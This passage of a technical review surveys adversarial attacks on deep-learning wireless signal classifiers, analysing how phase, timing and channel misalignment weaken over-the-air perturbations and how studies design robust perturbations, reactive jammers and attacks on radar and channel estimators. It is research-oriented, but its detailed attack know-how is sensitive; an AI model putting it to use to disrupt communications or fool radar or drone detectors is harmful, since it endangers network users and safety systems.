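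A universal perturbation avoids this problem, but the channel between the attacker and the receiver still alters it. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) notes that this channel can reduce the received power to just below the necessary level or turn the perturbation in a harmless direction. Only the receiver can measure the channel directly, but the attacker can estimate it by reciprocity, because radio waves take the same paths in both directions. Liu and colleagues listen to the base station's regular transmissions. Hou and colleagues listen to the receiver's acknowledgements, then divide the perturbation by the estimated channel so that the real channel restores it. Reciprocity only applies when both directions use the same frequency. Wi-Fi meets this condition, but many mobile networks put uplink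 and downlink in separate bands, so an attacker who overhears the base station does not learn the uplink channel.

The attacker also has to account for signal power. Liu and colleagues use public filings and specification sheets to correct for the difference in transmit power between the base station and their own radio. *DeepGuard* (2025) notes that the attacker does not know how strong the victim's signal is at the receiver, and so cannot tell how strong to make the perturbation. Knowing $h_i$ perfectly would not solve this, because the perturbation-to-signal ratio also depends on the victim's power.

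A good channel estimate does not provide synchronisation either. The estimate includes the phase difference between the oscillators when the attacker overheard the packet, but that difference has changed by the time the attacker transmits. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, expect that reliable phase alignment would need tight coordination with the communicating devices, so they assume a random phase.

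The word "unsynchronised" can also mean less than it seems to. Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, use it for a perturbation that needs no particular start time. A cable joined the clocks of their two radios to prevent a frequency offset. The assumptions of four studies compare as follows:

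| Study | Victim's signal | Attacker's own channel | Start time | Carrier frequency and phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Known in some attacks, unknown in others | Known exactly, or only its statistical distribution | Aligned | Aligned |
| Hou and colleagues | Unknown | Estimated from overheard acknowledgements | Aligned to the symbol | Random phase |
| Sandler and colleagues | Unknown | Not estimated | Not aligned | Shared frequency, random phase |
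| Liu and colleagues | Unknown | Estimated from overheard base station signals | Not aligned | Not aligned |

### Why alignment matters

For a small perturbation, the change in the loss is approximately the inner product of the model's gradient with the received perturbation. Kim and colleagues build their attacks on this approximation. Let the complex number $q_i$ hold the gradient on subcarrier $i$, with the I part as its real part and the Q part as its imaginary part. Then

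$$\Delta L \approx \mathrm{Re} \sum_i q_i^{*}\, u_i$$

where the star reverses the sign of the imaginary part. For a given received power, the most damaging perturbation points along the gradient, $u_i = c\,q_i$, and raises the loss by $c\sum|q_i|^2$. If the oscillators now turn the perturbation by $\varphi$, the result is

$$\Delta L \approx \mathrm{Re}\Big(e^{j\varphi}\, c\sum_i |q_i|^2\Big) = \cos\varphi \cdot c\sum_i |q_i|^2$$

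At 60 degrees the perturbation keeps half its effect, and restoring the full effect takes twice the amplitude, or four times the power. At 90 degrees it has no effect. Between 90 and 270 degrees the cosine is negative, so the perturbation lowers the loss and helps the model find the right answer. The effect averages to zero over all angles. Choosing a better perturbation does not change this, because the sum for any fixed perturbation is a complex number $S$, and its contribution $|S|\cos(\varphi + \arg S)$ also averages to zero.

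A perturbation whose effect averages to zero can still cause errors. If its amplitude is twice what it would need to change the model's answer when aligned, it succeeds whenever $\cos\varphi$ exceeds one half, which happens for a third of all angles. With ten times the necessary amplitude, and so a hundred times the power, it succeeds for 47 percent. In this linear picture, the share never exceeds one half.

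The frequency offset weakens an attack more when the model reads a longer stretch of signal. For example, a modulation classifier that reads 128 samples, recorded at a million samples per second, has a window of 128 microseconds. If the oscillators differ by 7 kHz, about 3 parts per million at a carrier frequency of 2.4 GHz, the relative phase rotates by 7,000 × 0.000128 = 0.896 turns, or 323 degrees, in that time. Even if the attacker matched the phase perfectly at the first sample, the perturbation would start to push the wrong way after 36 microseconds and continue to do so for more than half of the window.

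If every sample counts equally, a phase that makes $x$ turns across the window leaves at most the fraction

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi x)}{\pi x}\right|$$

of the aligned effect, whatever the starting phase. For $x = 0.896$ this is 11 percent. Making up the difference would take about 77 times the power.

The same formula covers a delay, with $x$ as the bandwidth times the delay. Across 20 MHz, a delay of 50 nanoseconds gives 20,000,000 × 0.00000005 = 1 turn from one edge of the band to the other. If all subcarriers have equal weight, their angles are spread evenly around the circle and the first-order effect vanishes. Light travels 15 metres in 50 nanoseconds, so an attacker who misjudged the distance by that much could lose the entire first-order effect. An error of 3 metres, or 10 nanoseconds, would still leave 94 percent of it.

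A perturbation with a narrower bandwidth tolerates delay better. If it occupies only 2 MHz, a delay of 50 nanoseconds shifts the phase at one edge of its band by 36 degrees relative to the other, and 98 percent of the effect remains once the attacker has corrected the common phase. However, the attacker can then exploit only the weaknesses in that part of the band.

The same calculation applies to claims that "loose" synchronisation is enough. Hou and colleagues require alignment only to the symbol and consider a timing resolution of 0.1 microseconds sufficient at a bandwidth of 10 MHz. An error of that size is tiny compared with a symbol, but it also rotates the phase by a full turn across the band. Their attack can therefore tolerate it only if the gradient's weight is uneven across the band or the effect does not depend on the first-order term.

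### The time it takes to react

An attacker who wants to transmit only during the victim's packets has to detect each packet first, which delays the attack until after the packet has started. Nguyen, Sahin and colleagues shortened this delay in *A Real-Time and Protocol-Aware Reactive Jamming Framework Built on Software-Defined Radios* (2014) by moving detection from the computer into the radio's programmable chip. The chip takes up to 1.28 microseconds to detect a rise in energy, or 2.56 microseconds to recognise a known preamble. Starting the transmission takes another 0.08 microseconds, for a total of up to 1.36 or 2.64 microseconds.

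A Wi-Fi preamble lasts 16 microseconds and is followed by a 4-microsecond header. The first half of the preamble has ten short patterns that help the receiver detect the packet. The receiver uses the two long patterns in the second half to estimate the channel. The jammer that Nguyen and colleagues built misses at most about a sixth of the preamble and can reach the part used for channel estimation.

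Ordinary equipment is much slower. In *Jamming WLAN Data Frames and Acknowledgments using Commodity Hardware*, Klingler and Dressler measured delays of 50 to 141 microseconds with a USB Wi-Fi adapter, depending on the data rate. Even after the shortest delay, the preamble, the header and seven data symbols have already been sent, so the attacker cannot affect a model that reads only the preamble. But a 1,500-byte packet at the highest rate they tested lasts about 244 microseconds, so the attacker's signal could still overlap with most of its data.

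LoRa leaves the attacker far more time, because each of the eight repeated patterns in the preamble lasts about a millisecond with the settings that Ma and colleagues used. Their attacker uses the first two patterns for detection and loses up to another millisecond to processing and signal travel, so the perturbation covers 63 to 75 percent of the preamble. When they added such late perturbations by computer, extra power brought the success rate close to that of a complete, aligned perturbation.

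In 5G, a reaction time of 2.64 microseconds would leave about 7 percent of a 36-microsecond symbol unperturbed, and with a reaction time of 50 microseconds the perturbation would start after the symbol had ended. But an attacker on a mobile network does not have to react. The base station broadcasts its timing for phones to follow, and the standard fixes the symbol boundaries, so the attacker can transmit on schedule. Distance then becomes the main source of timing error, because the broadcast takes time to reach the attacker and the perturbation takes the same time to travel back. Misjudging the distance by 7.5 metres causes an error of 25 nanoseconds each way, or 50 nanoseconds in total.

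### Ways round the problem, and their price

Fast reaction saves energy because the attacker transmits only when there is a signal to disturb. However, it requires custom programming of the radio, and detection can fail. Nguyen and colleagues' detector caught only slightly more than half of single long Wi-Fi preambles at signal-to-noise ratios above 5 dB. Fast reaction also only helps the attacker avoid missing the start of the signal; it doesn't remove smaller timing errors. Their radio takes a sample every 40 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one sample shifts the perturbation's phase by an amount that differs by 288 degrees between the edges of a 20 MHz band.

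Liu and colleagues chose continuous repetition instead, which needs no detector and covers the whole packet. But if the victim transmits a tenth of the time, a continuous attacker uses ten times as much energy as a reactive one with the same power, and its constant signal is easier to find. The repeated perturbation also arrives with an arbitrary time shift. A Wi-Fi receiver processes 64 samples per symbol, so there are 64 possible whole-sample shifts. If the 64 subcarriers had equal weight, only one shift would give the full first-order effect. At each of the other 63, the subcarriers' first-order contributions would cancel exactly.

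The third approach is to accept the random offsets and look for a perturbation that does damage under as many of them as possible:

$$\max_{\|v\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x + T_\tau(v),\; y\big)\Big]$$

Here $T_\tau$ is the transformation from the start of this section, and $\tau$ is its random phase, delay and noise. To approximate the average, Liu and colleagues draw several random values of $\tau$ and transform the current perturbation with each. They add the results to a batch of recorded inputs, average the losses, adjust the perturbation to raise this average, and cut it back to the permitted size. Bahramali and colleagues similarly rotate the perturbation during training. Sandler and colleagues rotate the recorded signals instead, and found this step crucial for perturbations that had to work over the air.

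Random phase and delay add only two unknown numbers, whereas the channel adds a separate complex number for every subcarrier. Liu and colleagues did not expect any single perturbation to work for all possible channels, so they compute it by averaging over phase and delay while using their measured estimate of the channel. The attacker has to recompute the perturbation whenever the channel changes.

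Optimisation cannot rescue the first-order effect, which averages to zero over random phases for every fixed perturbation. Any average gain has to come from the curvature of the loss. A simple case shows the cost. Suppose a model reads only the power on one subcarrier, where the signal has amplitude 1 and the perturbation amplitude $a$. The reading is

$$|1 + a e^{j\varphi}|^2 = 1 + 2a\cos\varphi + a^2$$

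The middle term averages to zero over random phases, leaving $a^2$. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −10 dB, $a$ is 0.316. An aligned perturbation raises the reading by 73 percent, and one with random phase raises it by 10 percent on average. At −20 dB the figures are 21 percent and 1 percent. Cutting the power to a tenth therefore shrinks the increase by a factor of about 3.5 for an aligned attacker and 10 for an unaligned one. Lack of synchronisation weakens the attack most at low power, where an adversarial perturbation would have its main advantage over ordinary jamming.

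### Where the first-order argument stops holding

Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation, described in the previous section, remained almost as harmful when they shifted it in time, which seems to contradict all this. Their classifier begins with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, so a shifted pattern can activate the same filters a few samples later. This probably explains much of the tolerance to shifts, which the gradient at one particular input does not capture. The test also changed only the start time and left out the random phase and the frequency offset between two radios.

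Receivers correct some offsets, but these corrections do not change the angle between the perturbation and the victim's signal. A receiver estimates the frequency, phase and delay mainly from the stronger signal, normally the victim's, and applies the same correction to everything it has recorded, so both signals rotate together. Training a classifier to recognise rotated signals does not remove the angle either. If the classifier's output stays the same when the whole input rotates, its gradient rotates with the input, and the perturbation still has to match the gradient's direction.

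In the experiments by Flowers and colleagues, time and frequency offsets move the signal and the perturbation together relative to the classifier's window, as happens when a transmitter perturbs its own signal. The measured losses show how fragile an input-specific perturbation is, but not the effect of misalignment between two radios.

Liu and colleagues attacked FIRE, a network that predicts the downlink channel from the uplink channel, and DLoc, which locates a device from the signals at four access points. Preparing the perturbation for random offsets made little difference against FIRE but a large difference against DLoc. Liu and colleagues think FIRE is less sensitive because it standardises frequency offsets and detection delays before the input reaches the network. If that correction rotates the legitimate signal and the perturbation equally, the offset between them remains, so this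 can be only part of the explanation. The researchers suggest DLoc is more sensitive because the perturbation reaches each of its four access points with a different misalignment.

A classifier with many classes has boundaries on several sides of an input. Kim and colleagues note that these boundaries are complicated and depend on both the power and the phase of the perturbation, so full power is not always the best choice. A perturbation arriving with the opposite phase moves the input away from one wrong class but may move it into another. A strong perturbation with random phase can therefore fool a real model more than half of the time, which would be impossible under the linear picture.

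## Simulations that include the channel between attacker and receiver

Jiang and colleagues compare their attack with 17 earlier ones, of which only four include the channel between the attacker and the receiver. In the other 13, the perturbation reaches the receiver exactly as the attacker designed it. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) set out to include the channel in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, and extended the work in a longer paper on channel-aware attacks. Despite the first paper's title, they sent no signals over the air. They multiplied each perturbation by a random simulated channel and added the result to a stored signal.

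### The simulated channel

The target is VT-CNN2, the modulation classifier that Sadeghi and Larsson had attacked, with the same 11 modulations and 128-sample inputs. Most tests use a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. Each sample $j$ of the perturbation passes through

$$h_j = K\left(\frac{d_0}{d}\right)^{\gamma}\psi\,h_{\mathrm{ray},j}$$

The bracket describes how the signal weakens with distance. The attacker is at distance $d = 10$ in units of the reference distance $d_0$, and the exponent $\gamma = 2.7$ models a city environment. The random factor $\psi$ represents shadowing by buildings and other obstacles. The last factor is Rayleigh fading, the standard model for a signal that arrives as many reflections with no dominant direct path.

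This model is harsher than a real channel in two respects. First, it applies the distance factor to the signal's amplitude, which gives a loss of 54 dB at distance 10. Sinha and Soysal, who repeat the experiments in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, note that the standard formula describes power, which makes the loss 27 dB. Second, the model gives each of the 128 samples its own fading coefficient, although real channels rarely change that fast. At 2.4 GHz, someone walking takes about 40 milliseconds to move half a wavelength, while 128 samples at a million samples per second last 0.128 milliseconds. Without long echoes, a real channel would multiply the whole perturbation by nearly the same complex number, rather than changing each sample differently as the simulated channel can.

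### Fitting a perturbation to a known channel

Kim and colleagues first give the attacker the classifier, the exact signal at the receiver and the exact channel. They compare three ways of using the channel. Let $q_j$ be the perturbation that would work best if there were no channel, and $v_j$ what the attacker transmits:

$$\text{inversion: } v_j \propto \frac{q_j}{h_j} \qquad \text{least squares: } v_j \propto \frac{h_j^{*}\,q_j}{|h_j|^2+\lambda} \qquad \text{maximum power: } v_j \propto h_j^{*}\,q_j$$

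Inversion delivers exactly the intended shape, but it uses most of the power on the samples where the channel is weakest. The maximum-power design corrects the phase of every sample and puts more power where the channel is strong. The least-squares design is the same as inversion when $\lambda = 0$ and approaches the maximum-power design as $\lambda$ grows.

Suppose two samples are equally important to the classifier and have channel strengths of 1 and 0.1. With a total transmit power of 1, inversion delivers an amplitude of about 0.1 on each, for a combined first-order effect of 0.2. The maximum-power design delivers 0.995 on the first sample and 0.01 on the second, for a combined effect of 1.005. Inversion would need about 25 times the power to match the maximum-power design. No other design with the same transmit power has a larger first-order effect than the maximum-power design.

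Kim and colleagues plot classifier accuracy against the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) but do not state the values, so their results amount to a ranking of the attacks. At low PNR, a perturbation designed without the channel barely lowers accuracy, and inversion also does poorly. The maximum-power design does much better, and is strongest when the attacker accepts any wrong label instead of targeting one of the ten. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure of the perturbation designed without the channel to changes in both phase and magnitude, but do not test the two separately.

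An attacker can make up for lost magnitude with a stronger amplifier, but correcting the phase requires knowledge of the channel. Sinha and Soysal's repetition partly separates the two effects. Their informed attacker raises its transmit power until the perturbation arrives at the intended strength, and it remains effective at every distance they test. To reach a PNR of 0 dB, it transmits at −24 dB from distance 1, at 4 dB from distance 10 and at 30 dB from distance 100. The channel-blind attacker transmits at the same power from every distance, so at long range it does worse partly because its perturbation arrives weaker.

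### Attackers who know less

An attacker who knows only the channel's statistical distribution can draw many random channels from it and compute a perturbation for each. Kim and colleagues then transmit the first principal component of these perturbations, much as Sadeghi and Larsson did with gradients. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's signal can use the same method with sample signals instead of sample channels. Kim and colleagues also try a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each perturbation to a few numbers. They average the compressed versions and expand the average into a single perturbation.

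An attacker who knew the exact channel and had 40 sample signals did more damage than one who knew the exact signal but only the channel's distribution. At high PNR, the first attacker also did more damage than one who knew both the signal and the channel and used inversion. In this simulation, knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the signal. The variational autoencoder improved on the principal component when the attacker knew the channel, but made little difference otherwise.

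Sinha and Soysal find that the attacker with statistical knowledge is much weaker than the informed one, even with no distance loss in the simulation. This fits the first-order argument of the previous section, since no fixed perturbation can match an unknown phase. They then simulate an attacker that misjudges the distance, planning for distance 10 and always transmitting at 4 dB. If the true distance is 20, the perturbation arrives about 8 dB too weak, and the attack fails at a planned PNR of 0 dB or less. The perturbation is 26 dB too weak at distance 100 and 28 dB too strong at distance 1, where the attack succeeds but is easy to detect. Misjudging the exponent has a similar effect. They conclude that attacks without a precise distance estimate are likely to fail, although an attacker who did not mind being noticed could transmit at higher power.

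A better design recovers some of the loss. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, Sinha and Soysal (2023) use knowledge of the classifier and the channel's distribution to train a neural network that generates a new perturbation for each use. During training, its output passes through a simulated channel to two other networks. One pushes the output to look like ordinary noise, and the other pushes it to resemble a gradient-based perturbation that has not passed through a channel. For the same drop in accuracy, the generator needs about 3 dB less PNR than the method of Kim and colleagues, which is about half the power.

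Sinha and Soysal also object to how earlier papers use the term "black-box". Some attacks with that label assume the attacker knows the channel, and others ignore the channel. The attacker in Sinha and Soysal's own paper knows the target classifier and its training data, so their attack is not black-box either.

Kim and colleagues test attackers who lack the target's weights. An attack built on a surrogate with the same structure as VT-CNN2 but different training data performed about as well as one where the attacker knew the classifier but not the channel. When the surrogate had an extra hidden layer of 256 units, the attack at high PNR was about as weak as one that ignored the channel.

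*Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) examines a further problem, the attacker's training data, in a different setting. A radio listens for a background transmitter and transmits only when its classifier reports noise. The attacker wants the radio to mistake the background signal for noise and transmit over it. To train a surrogate, the attacker listens to the same background transmitter and infers the labels from the radio's behaviour, taking a transmission to mean that the radio classified its input as noise.

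But the attacker receives the background signal through a different channel than the radio does. Kim and colleagues placed the attacker at several distances from the background transmitter, only one of which matched the radio's distance. Surrogates trained on signals with a different distribution severely limited the attack, even though the attacker knew the exact channel to the radio. Listening from nearby is therefore a poor substitute for the target's data, unless the attacker finds a place with similar reception.

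### Several receivers and several antennas

A perturbation fitted to one receiver's channel arrives at another with the wrong phases. Kim and colleagues tested this with two receivers whose classifiers had the same structure but different training data. A perturbation computed for the first receiver had no effect on the second. The difference in training data may have contributed to this failure, although the surrogate test suggests it matters less than the channel.

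This selectivity protects a system that compares the verdicts of several sensors in different places, such as one that authenticates users by their signals. To fool all of them with one transmission, the attacker can compute a perturbation for each receiver and send a weighted sum. Alternatively, it can combine the receivers' gradients first and search for a single direction:

$$v \propto \sum_i w_i\,H_i^{*}\,\nabla L_i$$

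Here $H_i$ is the channel to receiver $i$, $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient of its classifier's loss, and $w_i$ is the receiver's weight. The attacker does this for each wrong label, stepping in the direction that lowers the loss for that label, and keeps the label whose perturbation fools the most receivers.

The joint search beat the weighted sum at every PNR. Equal weights worked best when both channels had the same statistics. When the second channel's fading had twice the variance, the best weights were two thirds for the first channel and one third for the second, which gives the weaker channel more of the power. But the attacker has to know both classifiers, the signal at both receivers and both channels. Attacking more receivers also leaves less power for each. If the best directions for the receivers are perpendicular, as they would be with independent channels, an equal split gives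 each of two receivers half the power, and each of ten receivers a tenth.

More antennas can help the attacker, but only if it coordinates them. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*, first divided a fixed total power equally among several separate attackers with one antenna each. These attackers did not cooperate, and they lowered accuracy no further than a single attacker. The team then gave one attacker two antennas and full knowledge of both channels:

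| How the attacker uses two antennas | Compared with one antenna |
|---|---|
| More power to the antenna with the weaker channel | Worse |
| More power to the antenna with the stronger channel | About the same |
| All power to the better antenna for the whole input | Slightly better |
| Switch to the better antenna for every sample | Much better |

The second result is surprising because two antennas whose signals arrive in phase should deliver more power than one. The published algorithm may explain the result, since the amplitudes of its weights add up to one, which means two equally good antennas together transmit only half the permitted power.

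Switching antennas for every sample strengthened the attack most, and having more antennas strengthened it further, especially at low PNR. With Rayleigh fading alone, the better of two independent channels has on average 1.5 times the power gain of a single one, and the best of four has about 2.1 times. The advantage of switching for every sample depends on the simulated channel changing from sample to sample. If the channel stayed constant over the input, the same antenna would be best throughout, and switching would do no better than the third method in the table.

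### Learned transmitter-receiver pairs

A fading channel causes decoding errors even without an attack, so a high error rate under attack may be partly due to the channel. In their study of autoencoder links, Ho and colleagues therefore subtract the block error rate without an attack from the rate under attack on the same channel. When they tested one perturbation on several autoencoders, with noise but no fading, the attack raised the block error rate by about 0.05 to 0.06.

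In the fading tests, the attacker knows the type of link and the channel model but not the target's networks. The attacker trains several substitute autoencoders and searches for perturbations against all of them together, so that a good candidate against one can also improve the search against the others. The attacker then transmits the direction that the best perturbations have most in common. In the basic tests, at a signal quality of 14 dB (energy per bit relative to noise), increasing the number of substitutes from four to ten raised the target's block error rate from 0.0005 to 0.014, but fourteen were no more effective than ten.

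For the channel tests, Ho and colleagues set the signal quality to 4 dB and the attacker's transmit power to 6 dB below the signal's, and repeated each test ten times. They chart the added errors for each condition without listing the values:

| Simulated condition | Errors added by the attack |
|---|---|
| Noise only | Added errors; the new method has a clear lead over the older ones |
| Rician fading (a direct path plus reflections) | Added errors; again a clear lead |
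| Rayleigh fading (no direct path) | Added errors, on top of a higher error rate without an attack |
| Channel-estimation, timing or frequency errors | Added errors, by varying amounts |
| Strong additional path loss | Fewer added errors for every method |

Path loss weakens the attack partly by reducing the perturbation's power at the receiver. Because the attacker's transmit power is fixed, an extra 6 dB of loss on its path would lower the perturbation-to-signal ratio at the receiver from −6 to −12 dB. Subtracting the failure rate without an attack also limits the effect that can be measured on a bad channel. If 40 percent of blocks already fail, an attack can add at most 60 percentage points.

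In a separate comparison of total error rates, Ho and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each type of fading, so that errors caused by an unfamiliar channel would not be attributed to the attack. The attack still raised the error rate under both Rayleigh and Rician fading, although the differences between attack methods were sometimes small. They describe all of this work as simulation and leave hardware tests for later.

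### An attack on learned channel estimation

Hou and colleagues went beyond simulation and transmitted their perturbation from software-defined radios at 2.4 GHz. They targeted channel estimation, where an error makes the receiver decode the subsequent data incorrectly, even if the data arrive intact.

The attack has three parts. A random number starts each perturbation, so the receiver cannot learn a fixed pattern and subtract it. A generator turns this number into a perturbation that changes the channel estimate as much as possible for any transmitted symbol, within a power limit. A third component makes the output follow a Gaussian distribution, like ordinary noise. The attacker corrects for its own channel, as described in the previous section, with the same inversion that performed poorly in Kim and colleagues' simulation. But Hou and colleagues treat the channel as a single complex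 number, so all three designs transmit the same signal when scaled to the same power.

One study simulated attacks on three learned channel estimators in a network with two antennas at each end. One estimator removes noise from the channel matrix as if it were an image, one uses an untrained network as a noise filter, and one uses the similarity between successive signals. Each ran 1,000 times with the attack and 1,000 times without. Because nothing in the simulation moved, successive estimates should have agreed. Without the attack, 80 percent of the differences between estimates were below 0.01. With it, the differences exceeded 0.5 for all three estimators. When the perturbation had a Gaussian distribution, the receiver detected at most 8 percent of the attacks.

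These figures show that the attack disrupted the channel estimates, but not that it exploited a weakness of neural networks. Hou and colleagues report neither the perturbation's power nor a comparison with plain noise. If the true channel has magnitude 1, random interference with 35 percent of the pilot's amplitude, a PSR of −9 dB, would also make a conventional estimator's successive estimates differ by about 0.5. The experiment also does not measure the resulting bit errors.

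### What the attackers were allowed to know

| Study | Target model | Victim's signal | Channel to the receiver | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, single receiver | Known, or a surrogate | Exact, or sample signals | Exact, or its distribution | Aligned |
| Kim and colleagues, broadcast | All known | Exact at every receiver | Exact to every receiver | Aligned |
| Kim and colleagues, several antennas | Known | Exact | Exact from every antenna | Aligned |
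| Kim and colleagues, surrogate | Unknown | Exact, or as the attacker hears it | Exact | Aligned in the equations |
| Sinha and Soysal, repetition | Known | Sample signals | Exact, or fading statistics and a guessed distance | Aligned in the equations |
| Sinha and Soysal, generator | Known | Training data | Distribution | Aligned in the equations |
| Ho and colleagues, fading tests | Unknown, but type of link known | Unknown | Channel model | Aligned, except in tests of offsets |
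| Hou and colleagues, real radios | Known | Unknown | Estimated | Aligned to the symbol, random phase |

Simulations are most convincing when they show a well-informed attacker failing. The channel-blind attacker achieved little at low power, even though it knew the classifier and the exact signal and had perfect timing. A real attacker using the same method would lack most of those advantages, although its channel might distort the perturbation less.

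Successful simulated attacks are harder to interpret. They show that a damaging signal exists and can pass through the modelled channel, and they quantify the penalty for missing knowledge, such as 8 dB for misjudging the distance by a factor of two. Whether a separate radio could produce that signal depends on how well it can measure its channel and how closely it can align its transmission, and most of these simulations assume the alignment.

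## Simulations and recorded signals that measure the cost of misalignment

Some studies deliberately misalign the perturbation and measure how much of its effect remains. They use either computer-generated signals or recordings from real devices, but in all of them a computer adds the perturbation.

### Two early results that seem to disagree

Sadeghi and Larsson shifted their universal perturbation by a random number of samples, moving any samples that passed the end of the 128-sample window back to the start. An attacker who repeats a perturbation without pause would produce the same effect. They also computed the shifted perturbation on a surrogate model instead of the target. It still did nearly as much damage as the aligned perturbation computed on the target, which halves the classifier's accuracy at a PSR of −10 dB. They concluded that an attacker does not need to be synchronised.

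Flowers and colleagues found that input-specific FGSM perturbations were much more sensitive to misalignment. At a PSR of −12 dB, shifting the classifier's window by four samples, or half a symbol, raised its accuracy by 20 percent. Shifts of more than eight samples, or one symbol, did not weaken the attack further. A frequency offset of 0.1 percent of the sampling rate raised accuracy by about 10 percent, even though it turns the phase by only 46 degrees over 128 samples and the classifier had learned to handle offsets ten times as large. The signal and the perturbation moved together in these tests, unlike signals from two separate radios.

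The type of perturbation explains much of the disagreement. FGSM sets the sign of each of 256 numbers from the gradient for one signal at one position in the window. After a shift of a few samples, many of those signs no longer match the gradient. A universal perturbation isn't fitted to a particular signal, so a shift changes only its position in the window. Modulated data look much the same wherever the window begins, so a modulation classifier is unlikely to treat its tenth sample very differently from its fiftieth.

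Position matters more in radar, where an echo's place in the recording depends on the distance to the object. Guesmi and Alouani (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, recorded echoes from cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams on a university campus. Their ultra-wideband radar sent pulses a few nanoseconds long, and a convolutional network identified the object from the shape of the reflection. The network read 660 samples at a time and classified 99.3 percent of test recordings correctly.

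Guesmi and Alouani first attacked the network with PGD perturbations computed for each recording, with an amplitude limit of 0.002. Aligned perturbations caused errors in 87 percent of cases, and randomly shifted ones in 1 percent. Since the network was wrong on 0.7 percent of recordings without any attack, the shifted perturbations had practically no effect. When the amplitude limit was raised by up to a factor of five, shifting still reduced the success rate by at least 61 percent.

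A random shift also made ordinary universal perturbations 36 percent less successful at an amplitude limit of 0.05. A perturbation that works on most inputs therefore doesn't necessarily work at most positions. Convolutional layers don't guarantee that it will, since the radar network and Sadeghi and Larsson's classifier both begin with them. The two studies' results more likely differ because one used radar echoes and the other used modulated data, although neither study tested both kinds of signal.

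### Missing samples and shifted samples

A perturbation can also arrive incomplete if the attacker starts late or transmits intermittently to avoid detection. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) compared the effects of incomplete and misaligned perturbations in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*. They simulated Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals and trained classifiers to identify each signal's type from windows of 512 samples. An aligned FGSM perturbation at a PSR of −12 dB cut the accuracy of a recurrent network, which processes the samples in sequence, from about 91 percent to 13 percent.

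Shifting the perturbation by a single sample weakened the attack considerably. Its effect continued to decline up to a shift of about 100 samples, but it still did more damage than noise of equal power. When the test was repeated on the modulation classifier VT-CNN2, the decline levelled off at about ten samples. Beyond that, a weak perturbation, with a PSR of roughly −16 dB, did about as much damage as noise. Stronger perturbations lost less of their effect, which agrees with the earlier calculation that poor synchronisation weakens the attack most at low power.

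Zhang and colleagues also applied each perturbation to a later window than the one they had computed it for, so its position in the window was right but the signal was different. This also weakened the attack, so FGSM depends on the match with the signal as well as the position in the window. For the Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals, the loss levelled off at a delay of about 50 windows, which is only about 50 samples because consecutive windows start one sample apart.

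They argue, without testing it, that a universal perturbation would still work if delayed by whole windows, but not by part of a window. Sadeghi and Larsson's result contradicts this claim for modulation classifiers, while the radar result supports it for echoes.

Missing samples weakened the attack less than misalignment did. In this test, the attacker listens at the start of a transmission and then sends the rest of the perturbation in perfect alignment. The attack remained effective when fewer than 50 of the 512 samples were missing. Even with 300 missing, it did more damage than noise of equivalent energy. An attacker who starts late but in alignment may therefore do better than one who transmits throughout with poor timing.

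Ignorance of the model can cost the attacker as much as poor timing. At the same PSR of −12 dB and with perfect alignment, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on four surrogates for the recurrent network:

| Model on which the attacker computes the perturbation | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The target itself | 13 percent |
| Same design, trained from a different random start | 20 percent |
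| Same layers, different sizes | 35 percent |
| One layer fewer | 36 percent |
| Convolutional instead of recurrent network | 48 percent |

In the timing tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the target. A real attacker would face imperfect timing and incomplete knowledge together. The tests also leave out the random phase and the frequency offset between two radios.

### Perturbations designed for unknown timing

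Guesmi and Alouani recovered much of the lost effect by including random delays in the design. Their attacker broadcasts the perturbation $\delta$ in a continuous loop and wants it to change the classifier's output $C$ for most echoes $x$ at any shift $k$:

$$C\big(x + \mathrm{shift}(\delta, k)\big) \ne C(x)$$

The algorithm takes the recorded echoes one at a time, shifts the perturbation by a random delay and adds it to the echo. If the classifier still gives the original answer, the algorithm follows the gradient for several steps until the answer changes. It then undoes the delay, adds the correction to the common perturbation and cuts the result back to the permitted amplitude. After many rounds, the perturbation includes corrections for many echoes and delays.

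At an amplitude limit of 0.05, the resulting perturbation had a success rate 30 percent higher than the ordinary universal one when both arrived with random delays. However, the optimisation had put some of the perturbation's energy outside the radar's frequency range, so a filter that kept only the expected range made it 20 percent less effective. Guesmi and Alouani then applied the same filter after each update during the design. The final version reached 84 percent success despite random delays and the filter.

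Shorter perturbations are harder to notice, but they succeeded less often. With 600 samples and an amplitude limit of 0.02, the perturbation succeeded more than 54 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for random noise. All these attacks assume full knowledge of the classifier. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) describes a short, repeating waveform, also trained with random shifts, for attacking drone detectors.

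### Perturbations designed for unknown phase

Bahramali and colleagues addressed the angle between the two radios' oscillators instead of the delay. They trained a neural network $G$ that turns a random number $z$ into a perturbation, and rotated each perturbation by a random angle $\varphi$ before adding it to the received signal $y$. Leaving out the power limit and other constraints, the training problem is

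$$\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\varphi}\Big[\sum_{y} L\big(f(y + e^{j\varphi}G(z)),\, f(y)\big)\Big]$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the attack shifts the output of the target model $f$. The random number varies the perturbation from one transmission to the next, as in the attack by Hou and colleagues.

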